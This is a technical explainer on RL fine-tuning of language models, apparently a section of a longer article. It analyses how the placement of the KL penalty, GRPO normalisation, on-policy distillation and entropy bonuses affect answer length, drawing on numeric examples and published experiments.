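| k2 in the loss | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.095 | 0.0 | 0.330 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

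With KL in the reward, each weight is a sum from that token to the end of the answer, as in a return-to-go.

The effect on length can be seen at the second token, where the policy could have ended its answer but continued. The policy and the reference model gave the chosen token the same probability, so KL in the loss has no effect on it. KL in the reward gives it a weight of 0.4, because a later log-ratio is 0.4. If another 400 tokens had come before the end token, each with a log-ratio of 0.02, the second token's weight would be 8.4 with KL in the reward and still zero with KL in the loss. A token that ends the answer is weighted only by its own log-ratio under either placement, because nothing follows it.

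Zhang and Ba write the two gradients side by side and draw the same contrast. Yao and colleagues use the term "future KL" for the part of the gradient that is missing when the KL term is in the loss.

In the two-branch example from the previous section, when the branches score equally and KL is in the reward, 2 nats of useless drift reduce the long branch's best share from one half to 12 per cent. With KL in the loss, the share stays at one half because only the pull towards the reference model's even split affects the choice between branches. If the long branch scores higher by 0.1 and β is 0.05, its share is 50 per cent with KL in the reward and 88 per cent with KL in the loss.

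Putting KL in the loss thus removes the length incentive that comes from useless drift. It also removes the penalty for useful drift, which changes the optimum. Suppose the reference model chooses evenly between the short and long branches, and is always right in the short one but only a quarter of the time in the long one, with pass/fail scores and β = 0.05. With KL in the reward, the best policy takes the long branch 20 per cent of the time, which matches the odds among the reference model's correct answers. With KL in the loss, the policy learns to answer correctly in both branches, so their scores become equal and the split stays even. The closed-form optimum, in which equally good answers keep the reference model's odds whatever their length, therefore holds only when KL is in the reward. Both examples assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each choice, which real networks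 do not have.

Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient, but their proof treats the entire answer as a single action. In the example, the log-ratios sum to 0.5. Half the square of that sum has a derivative that gives every token a weight of 0.5, which on average has the same effect as the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 from k1 in the reward. Training software usually squares each token's log-ratio separately and then adds the results, which gives the weights 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4. The equivalence therefore holds for a one-token answer, or for a loss that squares the total, but not for the usual token-by-token loss.

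With k3 in the reward, the KL term for each additional token either lowers the total reward or leaves it unchanged, because e^(−ℓ) is never smaller than 1 − ℓ. A token with log-ratio ℓ = −0.4 adds 0.4 to the reward under k1 but subtracts 0.092 under k3. Yao and colleagues observe that the accumulated k3 term always acts as a penalty, even where a signal with both signs would be needed to separate helpful deviations from harmful ones.

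The mathematics doesn't settle whether k3 in the reward would make answers shorter or longer than k1 would. Both average to KL(s) in every state, so they penalize later tokens equally on average, although k1 sometimes gives a particular continuation a positive reward, which k3 never does. Through its effect on the current token, k3 can even make the end token rarer, as in the example above.

### Where the placements made little difference, and where they made a lot

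Tang and Munos first tested the estimates in small simulated problems with 100 possible answers. They started from a policy far from the reference model and tried to reduce the divergence between the two. Differentiating k1 as a loss made the divergence grow, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Differentiating k3 reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

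Tang and Munos then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A program rewarded answers that matched the known solution, and β was 0.001 in the main comparison. The k3 loss and a term with k2's gradient gave about the same reward for a given amount of drift. With the k1 loss, which does not regularise, the policy drifted further to reach the same reward at every β. Tang and Munos suggest that the first two performed alike because the policy stayed near the reference model, where the KL divergence and its forward version are almost equal.

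Distillation is a harder test because the student starts far from its teacher. In the paper's distillation experiment, an 8-billion-parameter student was trained to match a 70-billion-parameter teacher on the student's own answers to the same problems. The token-by-token loss with k2's gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence summed over the answer, while the k3 loss made little progress. Including the later log-ratios reduced the sum faster, and methods that cut the noise reduced it faster still.

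Part of that last gain could come from shorter answers, because a gradient that includes later log-ratios can also lower the sum by reducing length, as in *MiniLLM*. Tang and Munos do not report answer lengths, so the comparison shows only that the full gradient minimises the sum better, not that the student matches the teacher more closely token by token.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of placements in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt and used the mean return of the other four as each answer's baseline (leave-one-out).

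Only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient for the KL of the whole answer. It trained stably and gave the best models of the four combinations. Training was also stable with k3 in the loss. Putting k1 in the loss made some Qwen runs unstable, and every Llama run except the one at β = 0.1. With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at all four values of β for both models.

At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward outscored the one trained with the k3 loss by a relative average of 6 per cent on two mathematics tests and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama also did better with k1 in the reward, by 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the sciences. Shah and colleagues also compared the policies' entropy and forward KL, but neither explained the gap.

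When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run without a KL term outperformed every run with one, and larger values of β lowered accuracy. "Best" here means best among the runs with a KL term.

One of their additional experiments bears on why k3 in the reward failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient. That model beat the one with k3 in the loss alone and was the best of all on the tests outside mathematics. Its reward still included a non-negative penalty for every additional token, so those penalties were not enough to cause a collapse by themselves, at least in this setting. The missing path-wise part of the gradient is a more likely cause, together with the extreme values k3 takes when the policy samples a token it has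 made rare. In the example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, k3 is 94, which at β = 0.05 subtracts 4.7 from the reward, several times the reward for a correct answer.

Zhang and Ba argue the opposite, that the KL term belongs in the loss for reasoning models and agents, which write long texts and have reliable rewards. Their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-3B, trained to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 per cent across seven sets of questions. WARP, an earlier method with sequence-level KL and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, averaged 10.6 per cent. GRPO with token-level KL and a similar moving reference model reached 34.8 per cent. WARP is a separate training method, so the large gap may have causes besides where the KL term sits.

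A plausible reason for their view is that the sum of later log-ratios gets noisier as answers grow. In the two-token state, one log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.22 nats. The sum over 400 independent positions like this has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, and over 4,000 positions, 14 nats. At β = 0.05, 14 nats changes the reward by 0.7 points, nearly as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The first token's weight includes this noise if the KL term is in the reward, but only the noise of a single position if it is in the loss. The 1,024-token limit in the experiments by Shah and colleagues would have kept this problem small.

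### Why KL in the reward collapsed under GRPO

Putting the KL term in the reward worked best in the experiments just described, but when Yao and colleagues did this, training collapsed at all three model sizes they tried. The most likely explanation is how GRPO turns rewards into training signals.

GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer. Leave-one-out also compares answers with each other but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

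When the KL term is in the reward, dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the penalty. Suppose five answers are all correct and their log-ratios sum to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats respectively. With β = 0.01, the returns are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and their standard deviation is 0.014. GRPO's advantages are then +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. In a group with two right and three wrong answers, and no KL term, a right answer gets +1.22 and a wrong one −0.82. A difference of a few hundredths in the KL penalty can therefore affect the advantages as much as the difference between right and wrong.

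Reducing β doesn't help when all scores in a group are equal. β then multiplies both the differences between returns and their standard deviation, so it cancels, and the five advantages would be unchanged even at β = 0.0001. Leave-one-out doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so at β = 0.01 the answer with the least drift gets an advantage of only +0.025, while a right answer in the mixed group gets +0.75.

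Yao and colleagues generalize this argument. For pass/fail scores, they show that GRPO without a KL term follows the gradient of 2·arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50 per cent and about 10 when p is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Putting the KL term in the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation multiplies the KL gradient by a similar factor, so the penalty's strength varies from prompt to prompt and during training.

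Their remedy is to compute GRPO's advantage from the original scores and only then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards. The penalty keeps its intended strength, and each token is still penalised for the drift that follows it. They tested this future-KL method on three Qwen3 base models, with about 12,000 mathematics problems, five answers per prompt, a limit of 8,192 tokens and β = 0.01. The next table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and each year's set has 30 problems.

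| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no KL | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 |
| 4B, KL in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 4B, future KL | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| 30B, no KL | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 |
| 30B, KL in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 |
| 30B, future KL | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 |

At 30 billion parameters, the future-KL method won on all six benchmarks in the study. At 4 billion, it lost to KL in the loss on both AIME sets, by about 1.6 and 2.6 problems out of 30. KL in the loss led more clearly at that size on average accuracy over the 16 attempts, where it was ahead on all six benchmarks. At 1.7 billion, the results were mixed. The study therefore supports the future-KL method only at the largest size, and it tested models from a single family.

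The account based on group normalisation also fits results from Shah and colleagues. In a second set of experiments, they trained on answers written by older copies of the policy, using Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Training with k1 in the reward was stable, even where training without a KL term was not. Comparing answers within a group therefore doesn't make KL in the reward fail.

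The division distorts the penalty mathematically, and the collapse is consistent with that distortion, but none of these studies trained the same model with and without the division while holding everything else fixed. The experiments also differed in their models, values of β and answer limits. Yao and colleagues list β for their own method but not for the run that collapsed.

### What the experiments recorded about answer length

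Neither Tang and Munos nor Shah and colleagues report answer lengths, in the main text or the appendices. Yao and colleagues give no average lengths in their text or tables, but they remark in an appendix that the future-KL model "typically induces longer responses", and illustrate this with answers to one AIME problem. Both answers from the future-KL model are correct and both from the comparison model are wrong, so the example doesn't separate length from correctness. Still, it runs against the simple expectation that penalizing later drift makes answers shorter.

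Liu and colleagues found that response lengths varied less under k2 than under k3, with both terms in the loss and β = 0.5. Neither term penalizes a token for later drift, so the result doesn't show how response length differs when the KL term is in the reward rather than the loss.

The collapses are therefore not evidence of a length effect, though GRPO could produce one. In a group of equally correct answers, the one with the lowest total KL gets the highest advantage. If KL per token is steady, that will usually be the shortest answer, so training would favour ever shorter answers. Yao and colleagues do not report whether the collapsed models' answers became shorter, longer or only worse. Finding out would require recording length, total KL and KL per token throughout such a run.

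### Placement in practice

InstructGPT put k1 in the reward, and GRPO later made k3 in the loss common. Current software supports both. Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward and give the settings for three widely used libraries. In verl, `use_kl_in_reward` is set to true and `kl_penalty` to `kl`. SkyRL also needs `use_kl_in_reward` turned on, with `k1` as the estimator. OpenRLHF needs `k1` as the estimator and the KL loss option left off. This advice needs qualifying for GRPO's standard advantages, because the penalty would enter the reward before the division by the standard deviation.

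Developers who keep KL in the loss can correct its gradient. The training loss for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025, multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that sampled it. When the two policies are the same, this ratio is 1 and the value of k3 doesn't change, but the ratio's derivative is not zero and supplies the missing score-function part of the gradient for that token. The ratio also corrects for answers sampled from a slightly outdated policy, which the usual KL loss does not do.

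Zhang and Ba construct two estimates on the same principle, and verl offers a version with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. These corrections all restore the intended divergence in the current state, but none adds the later log-ratios, so the choice to keep writing still isn't penalized for the drift that follows.

Other developers have removed the KL term. Lambert lists recipes without it, Liu and colleagues mention DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, and Shah and colleagues note that the training library Prime-RL seems to have deleted its KL loss. However, ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, kept the k2 estimator in the loss and periodically reset the reference model. Zhang and Ba also found that they needed a small positive KL coefficient β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

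## When does the KL term make answers longer?

The KL term can make answers longer if the software samples tokens from different probabilities than it uses to compute the log-ratio. The average log-ratio can then turn negative, so the policy receives a positive reward, on average, for each token it adds. Answers have also grown to the length limit in on-policy distillation, where a KL term is the whole training signal. Most versions of that method don't reward length, but training can make the end token rarer or repetition more likely.

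### How the penalty becomes a payment

Let q stand for the probabilities from which the software actually draws each token. In any state, the average log-ratio is then

Σₐ q(a) · [log π(a) − log ρ(a)] = KL(q ‖ ρ) − KL(q ‖ π).

If q equals π, the last term is zero and the ordinary KL divergence remains. If q is closer to the reference model than to the policy, the average is negative and the KL term adds to the reward. This addition is at most β·KL(q ‖ π) per token, so it can be large only if q is far from π.

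Top-k sampling can create such a gap. The software keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, but the log-ratio still uses the original probabilities. The *Training FAQ* for Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library TRL warns about this setting. Suppose the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.95 under the reference model, and their relative odds are the same under both. Each kept token then has a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.95), or −0.642.

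If the KL term adds 0.032 to the reward per token at β = 0.05, it adds 16 over 500 tokens. When a correct answer scores 1, about 31 extra tokens add the same amount. Training therefore favors answers that run to the length limit.

The text could still look normal, because half of the policy's probability can sit on tokens that the software never draws, and the software rescales the probabilities of the rest. In this example, q is only 0.05 nats per token from the reference model. With GPT-2's vocabulary and k = 50, each token that is never drawn would have a probability of about one in 100,000.

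The usual update doesn't optimise for this flattened policy, because it treats the log-ratio as a fixed number. A formula used in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) suggests how training could still produce it. When q differs from π, a positive average advantage in a state moves the policy towards q, and a negative one moves it away. Under top-k sampling, moving away from q means shifting probability to the discarded tokens. Updates in states that usually lead to bad scores could therefore flatten the policy. Once it is flat, the KL term's rewards on later tokens enter the return-to-go and favour continuing the answer.

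### A forced minimum length

Some software enforces a minimum length by blocking the end token until the answer has enough tokens. Suppose the policy gives the blocked end token a probability of 0.99, while the reference model gives it almost none. The software then samples from the other tokens, which share the remaining 0.01. If their odds relative to one another are the same as in the reference model, each has a log-ratio of about log 0.01, or −4.6.

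At β = 0.05, the policy receives a KL reward of 0.23 per token, or 11.5 over a 50-token minimum. Once the end token is no longer blocked, the policy stops almost at once, because that token already has a probability of 0.99. Answers settle at the minimum length, which may be shorter or longer than they would otherwise be. Without the block, the same policy would usually return an empty answer.

Hugging Face's documentation and a post on its forum give opposite descriptions of this case. The current FAQ says the policy gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens very high ones. In *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user quotes the same passage with a very high probability for the end token and very low ones for the others. Only the forum version is consistent with a negative log-ratio, which requires the policy to give the drawn tokens less probability than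 the reference model does. In the FAQ's version, if the reference model gave the end token a probability of 0.05 and the policy gave it zero, the log-ratios would average at least +0.05, which is a small penalty.

The quoted passage also covers padding, the filler that software adds after short answers so that all answers in a batch have the same length. If the software mistakenly includes padding in the KL sum, the policy can gain reward by giving the filler token a low probability. This error favours short answers, which receive more padding.

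Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution during training, with no top-k or top-p cut and no minimum length. (Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability p.) A strongly negative KL total is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. In *Unstable PPO training*, another forum post, a user reports a KL total of −5,530, which would add 276 to the return at β = 0.05. The probability ratios in that run had also exploded, so the sampling settings may not have been the cause.

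### Mismatch between inference and training software

Current systems usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two can give a token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they differ in numerical precision and the order of calculations. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can change which parts of the network process a token.

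The average difference is usually small. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports this, but finds that a few extreme tokens differ by up to 1.0, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. If KL(q ‖ π) averaged 0.001 nats per token, the resulting reward at β = 0.05 would be at most 0.05 over a thousand tokens. Li and colleagues found that the numerical discrepancy stays roughly constant during training. The top-k reward, however, grows as the policy flattens.

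Outdated weights may be a more serious problem. To save time, many systems let the inference program keep generating text with an older copy of the policy. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case where the copy kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps. If the initial model were also the reference model for a KL penalty, q would equal ρ. The average log-ratio would then be −KL(ρ ‖ π), which is never positive, so the penalty would on average add reward for every token on which the policy had drifted. With 0.02 nats of drift per token and β = 0.05, the added reward is 0.001 per token, the same size as the penalty in earlier examples but with the opposite sign.

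In that test, Qwen3-0.6B learned to solve Countdown number puzzles. Its accuracy was 46.5 per cent with an up-to-date copy, but fell to 0.2 per cent without a correction. The best standard correction reached 32.0 per cent. It weights each token by a capped ratio of its current to its old probability and removes the average pull towards or away from q. These results are for accuracy, and the reward for length is deduced from the formula.

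For top-p sampling, Li and colleagues recommend that the inference program report q, the probabilities it actually sampled from. If the KL penalty also used q in place of π, its average would be KL(q ‖ ρ), which cannot be negative.

### Why distillation often ignores later tokens

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own answers, as *MiniLLM* did. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.

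*MiniLLM* included all later rewards in each token's update, which led to short outputs. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this length bias and high variance as problems with summing all the rewards this way. It notes that a common approach uses only the immediate log-ratio.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its main argument on variance. If rewards and gradients are bounded, its worst-case bound on the variance grows with the square of the answer's length when each token uses only its immediate reward, and with the fourth power when each token also uses all later rewards. In two small simulated tasks, giving later rewards more weight generally made the gradients noisier. With full weight, the policy drifted instead of moving consistently towards its target.

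*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a discount factor γ that can be set anywhere from 0, which counts only the immediate reward, to 1, which counts the full sum. Xie and colleagues instead normalise the later rewards by length, as *MiniLLM* did. If the mismatch is a constant 0.05 nats per token, the later rewards count as −0.05 whether 10 or 1,000 tokens remain, so a long continuation is penalised no more than a short one. Xie and colleagues report that their version discourages both very short and very long answers.

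### What the immediate log-ratio leaves out

Removing the penalty on later tokens doesn't add a reward for them, so it is not enough by itself to make answers longer. It does remove a pressure towards stopping, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*.

Let p be the student's probability for the end token in some state, and let C be the expected KL divergence over the rest of the answer, counting zero if the student stops now. The expected update to the end token's logit (its score before the network converts scores into probabilities) is p times the difference between the weight on stopping and the average weight over all choices. Including later mismatch lowers the average weight by C and leaves the weight on stopping unchanged, so the full sum pushes the end token's logit up by p·C more than the immediate log-ratio does.

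For example, let p = 0.2 and suppose any continuation leads to 5 nats of later mismatch. Then C = 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the missing push is 0.8. If p is 0.001, C is almost 5 but the missing push is about 0.005. So the full sum gives little direct help to a student that already assigns the end token a very low probability.

The missing push also shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why answers from Llama and Gemma students grew and then shortened, even after the team had fixed another problem with stopping. They do not claim that the immediate log-ratio must lengthen answers, since it can still raise the end token's probability where the teacher strongly favours stopping.

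### Repetition that fills the length limit

In some runs, answers grew suddenly. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) studied three student–teacher pairs in *Demystifying OPD*. The students were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. After supervised training on 33,000 examples, distillation used another 13,000 mathematics problems and weighted each token by the immediate log-ratio.

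At first accuracy rose and repetition was rare. About half of the smaller student's training answers hit the length limit, as did 23 per cent of the larger student's. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of answers hitting the limit rose towards 100 per cent in all three pairs, and the share that were highly repetitive rose from near zero to between 30 and 60 per cent. An answer counted as highly repetitive if file compression could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold. Accuracy on the MATH500 test fell sharply at nearly the same time.

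Repeated text is easy to predict for both the teacher and the student. Suppose an answer has fallen into a loop, which the student continues with probability 0.95 and the teacher with probability 0.99. Continuing gets a reward of log(0.99/0.95), or +0.04, and leaving gets log(0.01/0.05), or −1.61. The average over the student's choices is still negative, as it must be, but the update makes leaving the loop less likely. The immediate log-ratio depends only on the two models' probabilities for the next token, so it doesn't measure the quality of the whole answer.

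Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens received larger rewards than other tokens throughout training. Before the collapse, repeated tokens were too rare to matter much. Afterwards, they made up about 30 per cent of all tokens, and their average rewards were four to nine times those of other tokens. Long loops also add more tokens to each update, which can reinforce the loops further.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from before training, comparing a successful student–teacher pair with one that collapsed. The results below come from AIME problems, and "repetitive" refers to severe repetition.

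| Model | Mean length (tokens) | Truncated | Repetitive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Its student, before | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Its student, after | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Its student, before | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Its student, after | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% | 5.4% |

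Before training, Cui and colleagues ranked each student's answers by the average reward they would receive. In the successful pair, higher-ranked answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In the Qwen3-4B pair, they were longer and more repetitive, although the teacher almost never generated such text. The reward therefore already favoured longer, more repetitive answers before the first update, and training made them more common.

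When Cui and colleagues excluded truncated answers from the loss, the student recovered from the collapse, and its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent. A student that had supervised training first never collapsed. The first result is stronger evidence that learning from overlong answers sustains the collapse, because the supervised training changed much more about the student.

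Luo and colleagues added two remedies. One was a second KL loss, with the initial student as the reference model, which helps control a problem that arises from the first KL term by keeping the student near its starting point. The other was supervised training on good solutions. With one teacher, accuracy was 28.0 per cent without either remedy, 29.7 with the second KL loss alone and 35.7 with both. Using both also prevented the sudden collapse, although truncation and repetition still rose slightly late in one run.

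### When student and teacher use different end tokens

A student can also lose the ability to stop because the teacher ends its answers with a different token. Base models often use an end-of-text token, while chat models often use an end-of-turn token. Yang and colleagues studied this in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, with math problems and a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer.

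Early in training, the student gave its end token a probability of about 0.8 when an answer was complete. The teacher put most of its stopping probability on the other end token. If the teacher gave the student's token a probability of 0.001, the student would get a reward of log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, for choosing it, even though both models gave stopping a high probability. Training lowered the probability of the student's end token to near zero, and many answers reached the length limit.

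The student had almost no chance to learn the teacher's marker instead, because it gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and so would almost certainly never sample it in the run's 12,800 answers.

Yang and colleagues compared four fixes.

| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| The software accepts either marker as the end of an answer | Almost the same growth as before |
| The teacher's probabilities for all end tokens go to the student's usual one | Length close to the teacher's |
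| All end tokens count as one stop action, for both models | Length close to the teacher's |
| The teacher's stopping probability goes to one end token, and the student can draw no other | Length close to the teacher's |

Accepting either marker fails because the student almost never samples the teacher's marker and is still penalized for its own. The other three fixes correct the reward. If the teacher in the example gives its own marker a probability of 0.95, its total stopping probability is 0.951, and the student's reward for stopping is log(0.951/0.8), or about +0.17, instead of −6.7.

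Counting all end tokens as one action also shortened answers from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though Llama's remained much longer than the teacher's. The Gemma student and teacher have the same end tokens in their configuration files but tend to use different ones, so comparing the files would not reveal the problem.

Fu and colleagues had earlier left problematic special tokens out of the loss, which raised a student's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7 per cent. *SimpleOPD* (2026) does the same and adds a KL loss towards the initial student, to counter rapid growth in answer length in larger models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Leaving out the end token removes a misleading penalty, along with any useful signal about when to stop.

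Different end tokens do not explain every case. Yang and colleagues also distilled K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. When the student started from the pretrained checkpoint, it learned the teacher's end token because it already gave that token some probability. But later in the run, nearly all its answers ran until they hit the length limit. The same thing happened when all end tokens counted as one action. Yang and colleagues leave the cause open.

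The Qwen3 collapse that Cui and colleagues studied involved the same two models as Yang and colleagues' main experiment, so different end tokens may have contributed to it too. The supervised training that prevented the collapse could have taught the student to use the teacher's end token. But end tokens alone can't easily explain the recovery after truncated answers were left out, because the remaining answers had all ended normally and any penalty on the student's end token would have continued.

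### Students that find no place to stop

A student model can fail to stop even when it uses the same marker as its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distils Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models that reason at length, close the reasoning with a marker and then answer. Each token's weight is its immediate reward, limited to between −1 and 1. At the sixth training step, the share of responses that included the closing marker dropped abruptly for all three students.

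| Student | Closed, steps 1–5 | Closed, steps 6–10 | Stops with a correct answer before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 61.7% | 21.1% | 52.1% |
| 1.7B | 44.5% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.6B | 58.3% | 11.3% | 4.2% |

Where the students closed their reasoning, the teacher usually gave the marker a high probability, with medians of 0.98, 0.76 and 0.67 from the largest student to the smallest. But throughout a typical answer that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability for the marker never exceeded about 10⁻⁷. Training could therefore reinforce stops that the student already made, but it gave almost no signal about where an unfinished answer should stop.

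Training mainly removed stops that came with wrong answers. In a separate test with the officially trained 0.6B model, the share of answers that stopped and were correct was 30.5 per cent before distillation and 31.1 per cent after it, while most of the stops with wrong answers disappeared. Lengthening every answer by the same factor would have cut the share of correct stops to 22.9 per cent, so the length limit alone doesn't explain the change. The smallest students lost most of their stops because so few had come with correct answers.

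Students distilled without the separate reasoning phase kept ending their answers, even though they started from base models like the student in Yang and colleagues' main experiment. The two studies used the same problem collection and limit of 7,168 tokens. Limiting each reward to no lower than −1 may be part of the reason, because it would have weakened a penalty like the −6.7 in the end-token example. The two teams' software may also have handled end tokens differently.

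Including later rewards would probably not teach these students where to stop. Wherever the officially trained 0.6B model had not closed its reasoning, it ranked the closing marker tens of thousands of places below the top token. The marker's probability p is then so small that the extra push p·C is close to zero, even when the later mismatch is large.

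## Does an entropy bonus favour longer answers?

An entropy bonus favours longer answers if it is given as a reward at every token and counts towards the return-to-go. The entropy of a choice among tokens is never negative, so every further token adds to the return, and if the bonus has a large enough weight, the best policy never stops. Most language-model training instead uses entropy as a loss term, which only makes the current choice more random. This term doesn't reward continuing, and it can make answers longer or shorter. In recent experiments, entropy and length mostly rose and fell together, but in one direct comparison the run with the longest answers had half the baseline's entropy.

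### The agent that would not finish

In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) separated the two uses of entropy in soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for controlling simulated robots. SAC adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, and it also raises entropy directly when it updates the policy. They call the second use an entropy cost, which corresponds to the entropy loss term for language models. They point out that the entropy reward stops when an episode ends, so it changes the value of ending the episode.

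Their simplest test is a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and moves one node left or right at each step. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right-hand node, which ends the episode. The policy picks a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers from 0.8 upwards move the agent right. If it picks uniformly, its entropy is log 2, about 0.7 nats. At α = 0.2 the entropy reward is then 0.14 per step, or 0.09 after the step penalty. Wandering for the full 50 steps earns about 4.5 before discounting, whereas walking straight to the end stops the rewards after four steps.

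With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress on this task. When the algorithm adjusted α during training, the agent learned to finish every time, but slowly, because finishing only becomes attractive once the entropy reward falls below 0.05 per step.

The same thing happened to a two-legged robot that could earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. After about a million training steps, the robot, trained with SAC, began doing the splits and sitting on the ground without moving forward. Most episodes ran to the 1,600-step limit while it collected entropy rewards. These rewards had faded by about 1.2 million training steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

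Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the reward but subtracts its running average, so the average step earns no entropy reward. A baseline would not have this effect. Both versions solved the chain, and both walking robots soon stopped doing the splits. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACLite did better than SACZero.

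To test this explanation, the researchers changed the chain so that the last node no longer ended the episode. All three algorithms then did equally well, as expected if the problem comes from entropy rewards stopping when the episode ends. But an entropy reward doesn't always cause visible harm. On three standard running tasks where an episode ends early if the robot gets into a bad position, SAC learned about as well as the other two algorithms.

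Token entropy is never negative, so an entropy bonus on text can only reward continuing. Robot actions are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. When it is, the bonus becomes a penalty at each step, and the agent tends to end the episode too soon.

### The best policy under an entropy reward

If the reward includes both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, each further token changes the expected return by α·H(s) − β·KL(s), apart from any effect on the score. With the earlier KL penalty of 0.001 per token and a typical entropy of 0.3 nats, this change is positive when the entropy weight α is above 0.0033. By the stop-or-continue rule, the policy then gains from extra tokens that leave the score unchanged.

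That calculation holds the policy fixed, but training can also raise its entropy. Suppose first that there is no KL penalty. The token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole answer, so the expected return is the average of r(y) − α·log π(y). The rearrangement that gave the KL optimum now gives

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reference model has dropped out, and with it everything that made long strings of random tokens improbable.

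With V tokens besides the end token, there are V^L possible answers of length L. If all answers have the same score, the total weight on answers of a given length grows by a factor of V with each additional token. The weights have a finite sum only if the score falls by more than α·ln V per token. With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.001, this threshold is 0.0108 per token, so the entropy bonus for about 93 tokens of uniformly random text would equal a correct answer's score of 1.

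A trained policy starts far from that extreme, so the bonus that matters early in training is smaller. At an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, the same α adds only 0.0003 per token, or 0.3 over a thousand tokens.

A KL penalty brings the reference model ρ back. The objective becomes the average of

r(y) + β·log ρ(y) − (α + β)·log π(y),

because the KL penalty and the entropy reward both contain log π(y). Dividing by α + β and rearranging as before gives

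π*(y) = ρ(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α + β)) / W,

where W is the new normalising constant.

The exponent β/(α + β) is below 1, so the entropy reward moves the reference model's odds between two answers with equal scores closer to even. If one answer is 100 times as likely as the other under the reference model and α equals β, it is only 10 times as likely under the best policy. This raises the total probability of long answers, because each one has a low probability under the reference model but there are a great many of them.

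### How little entropy reward it takes

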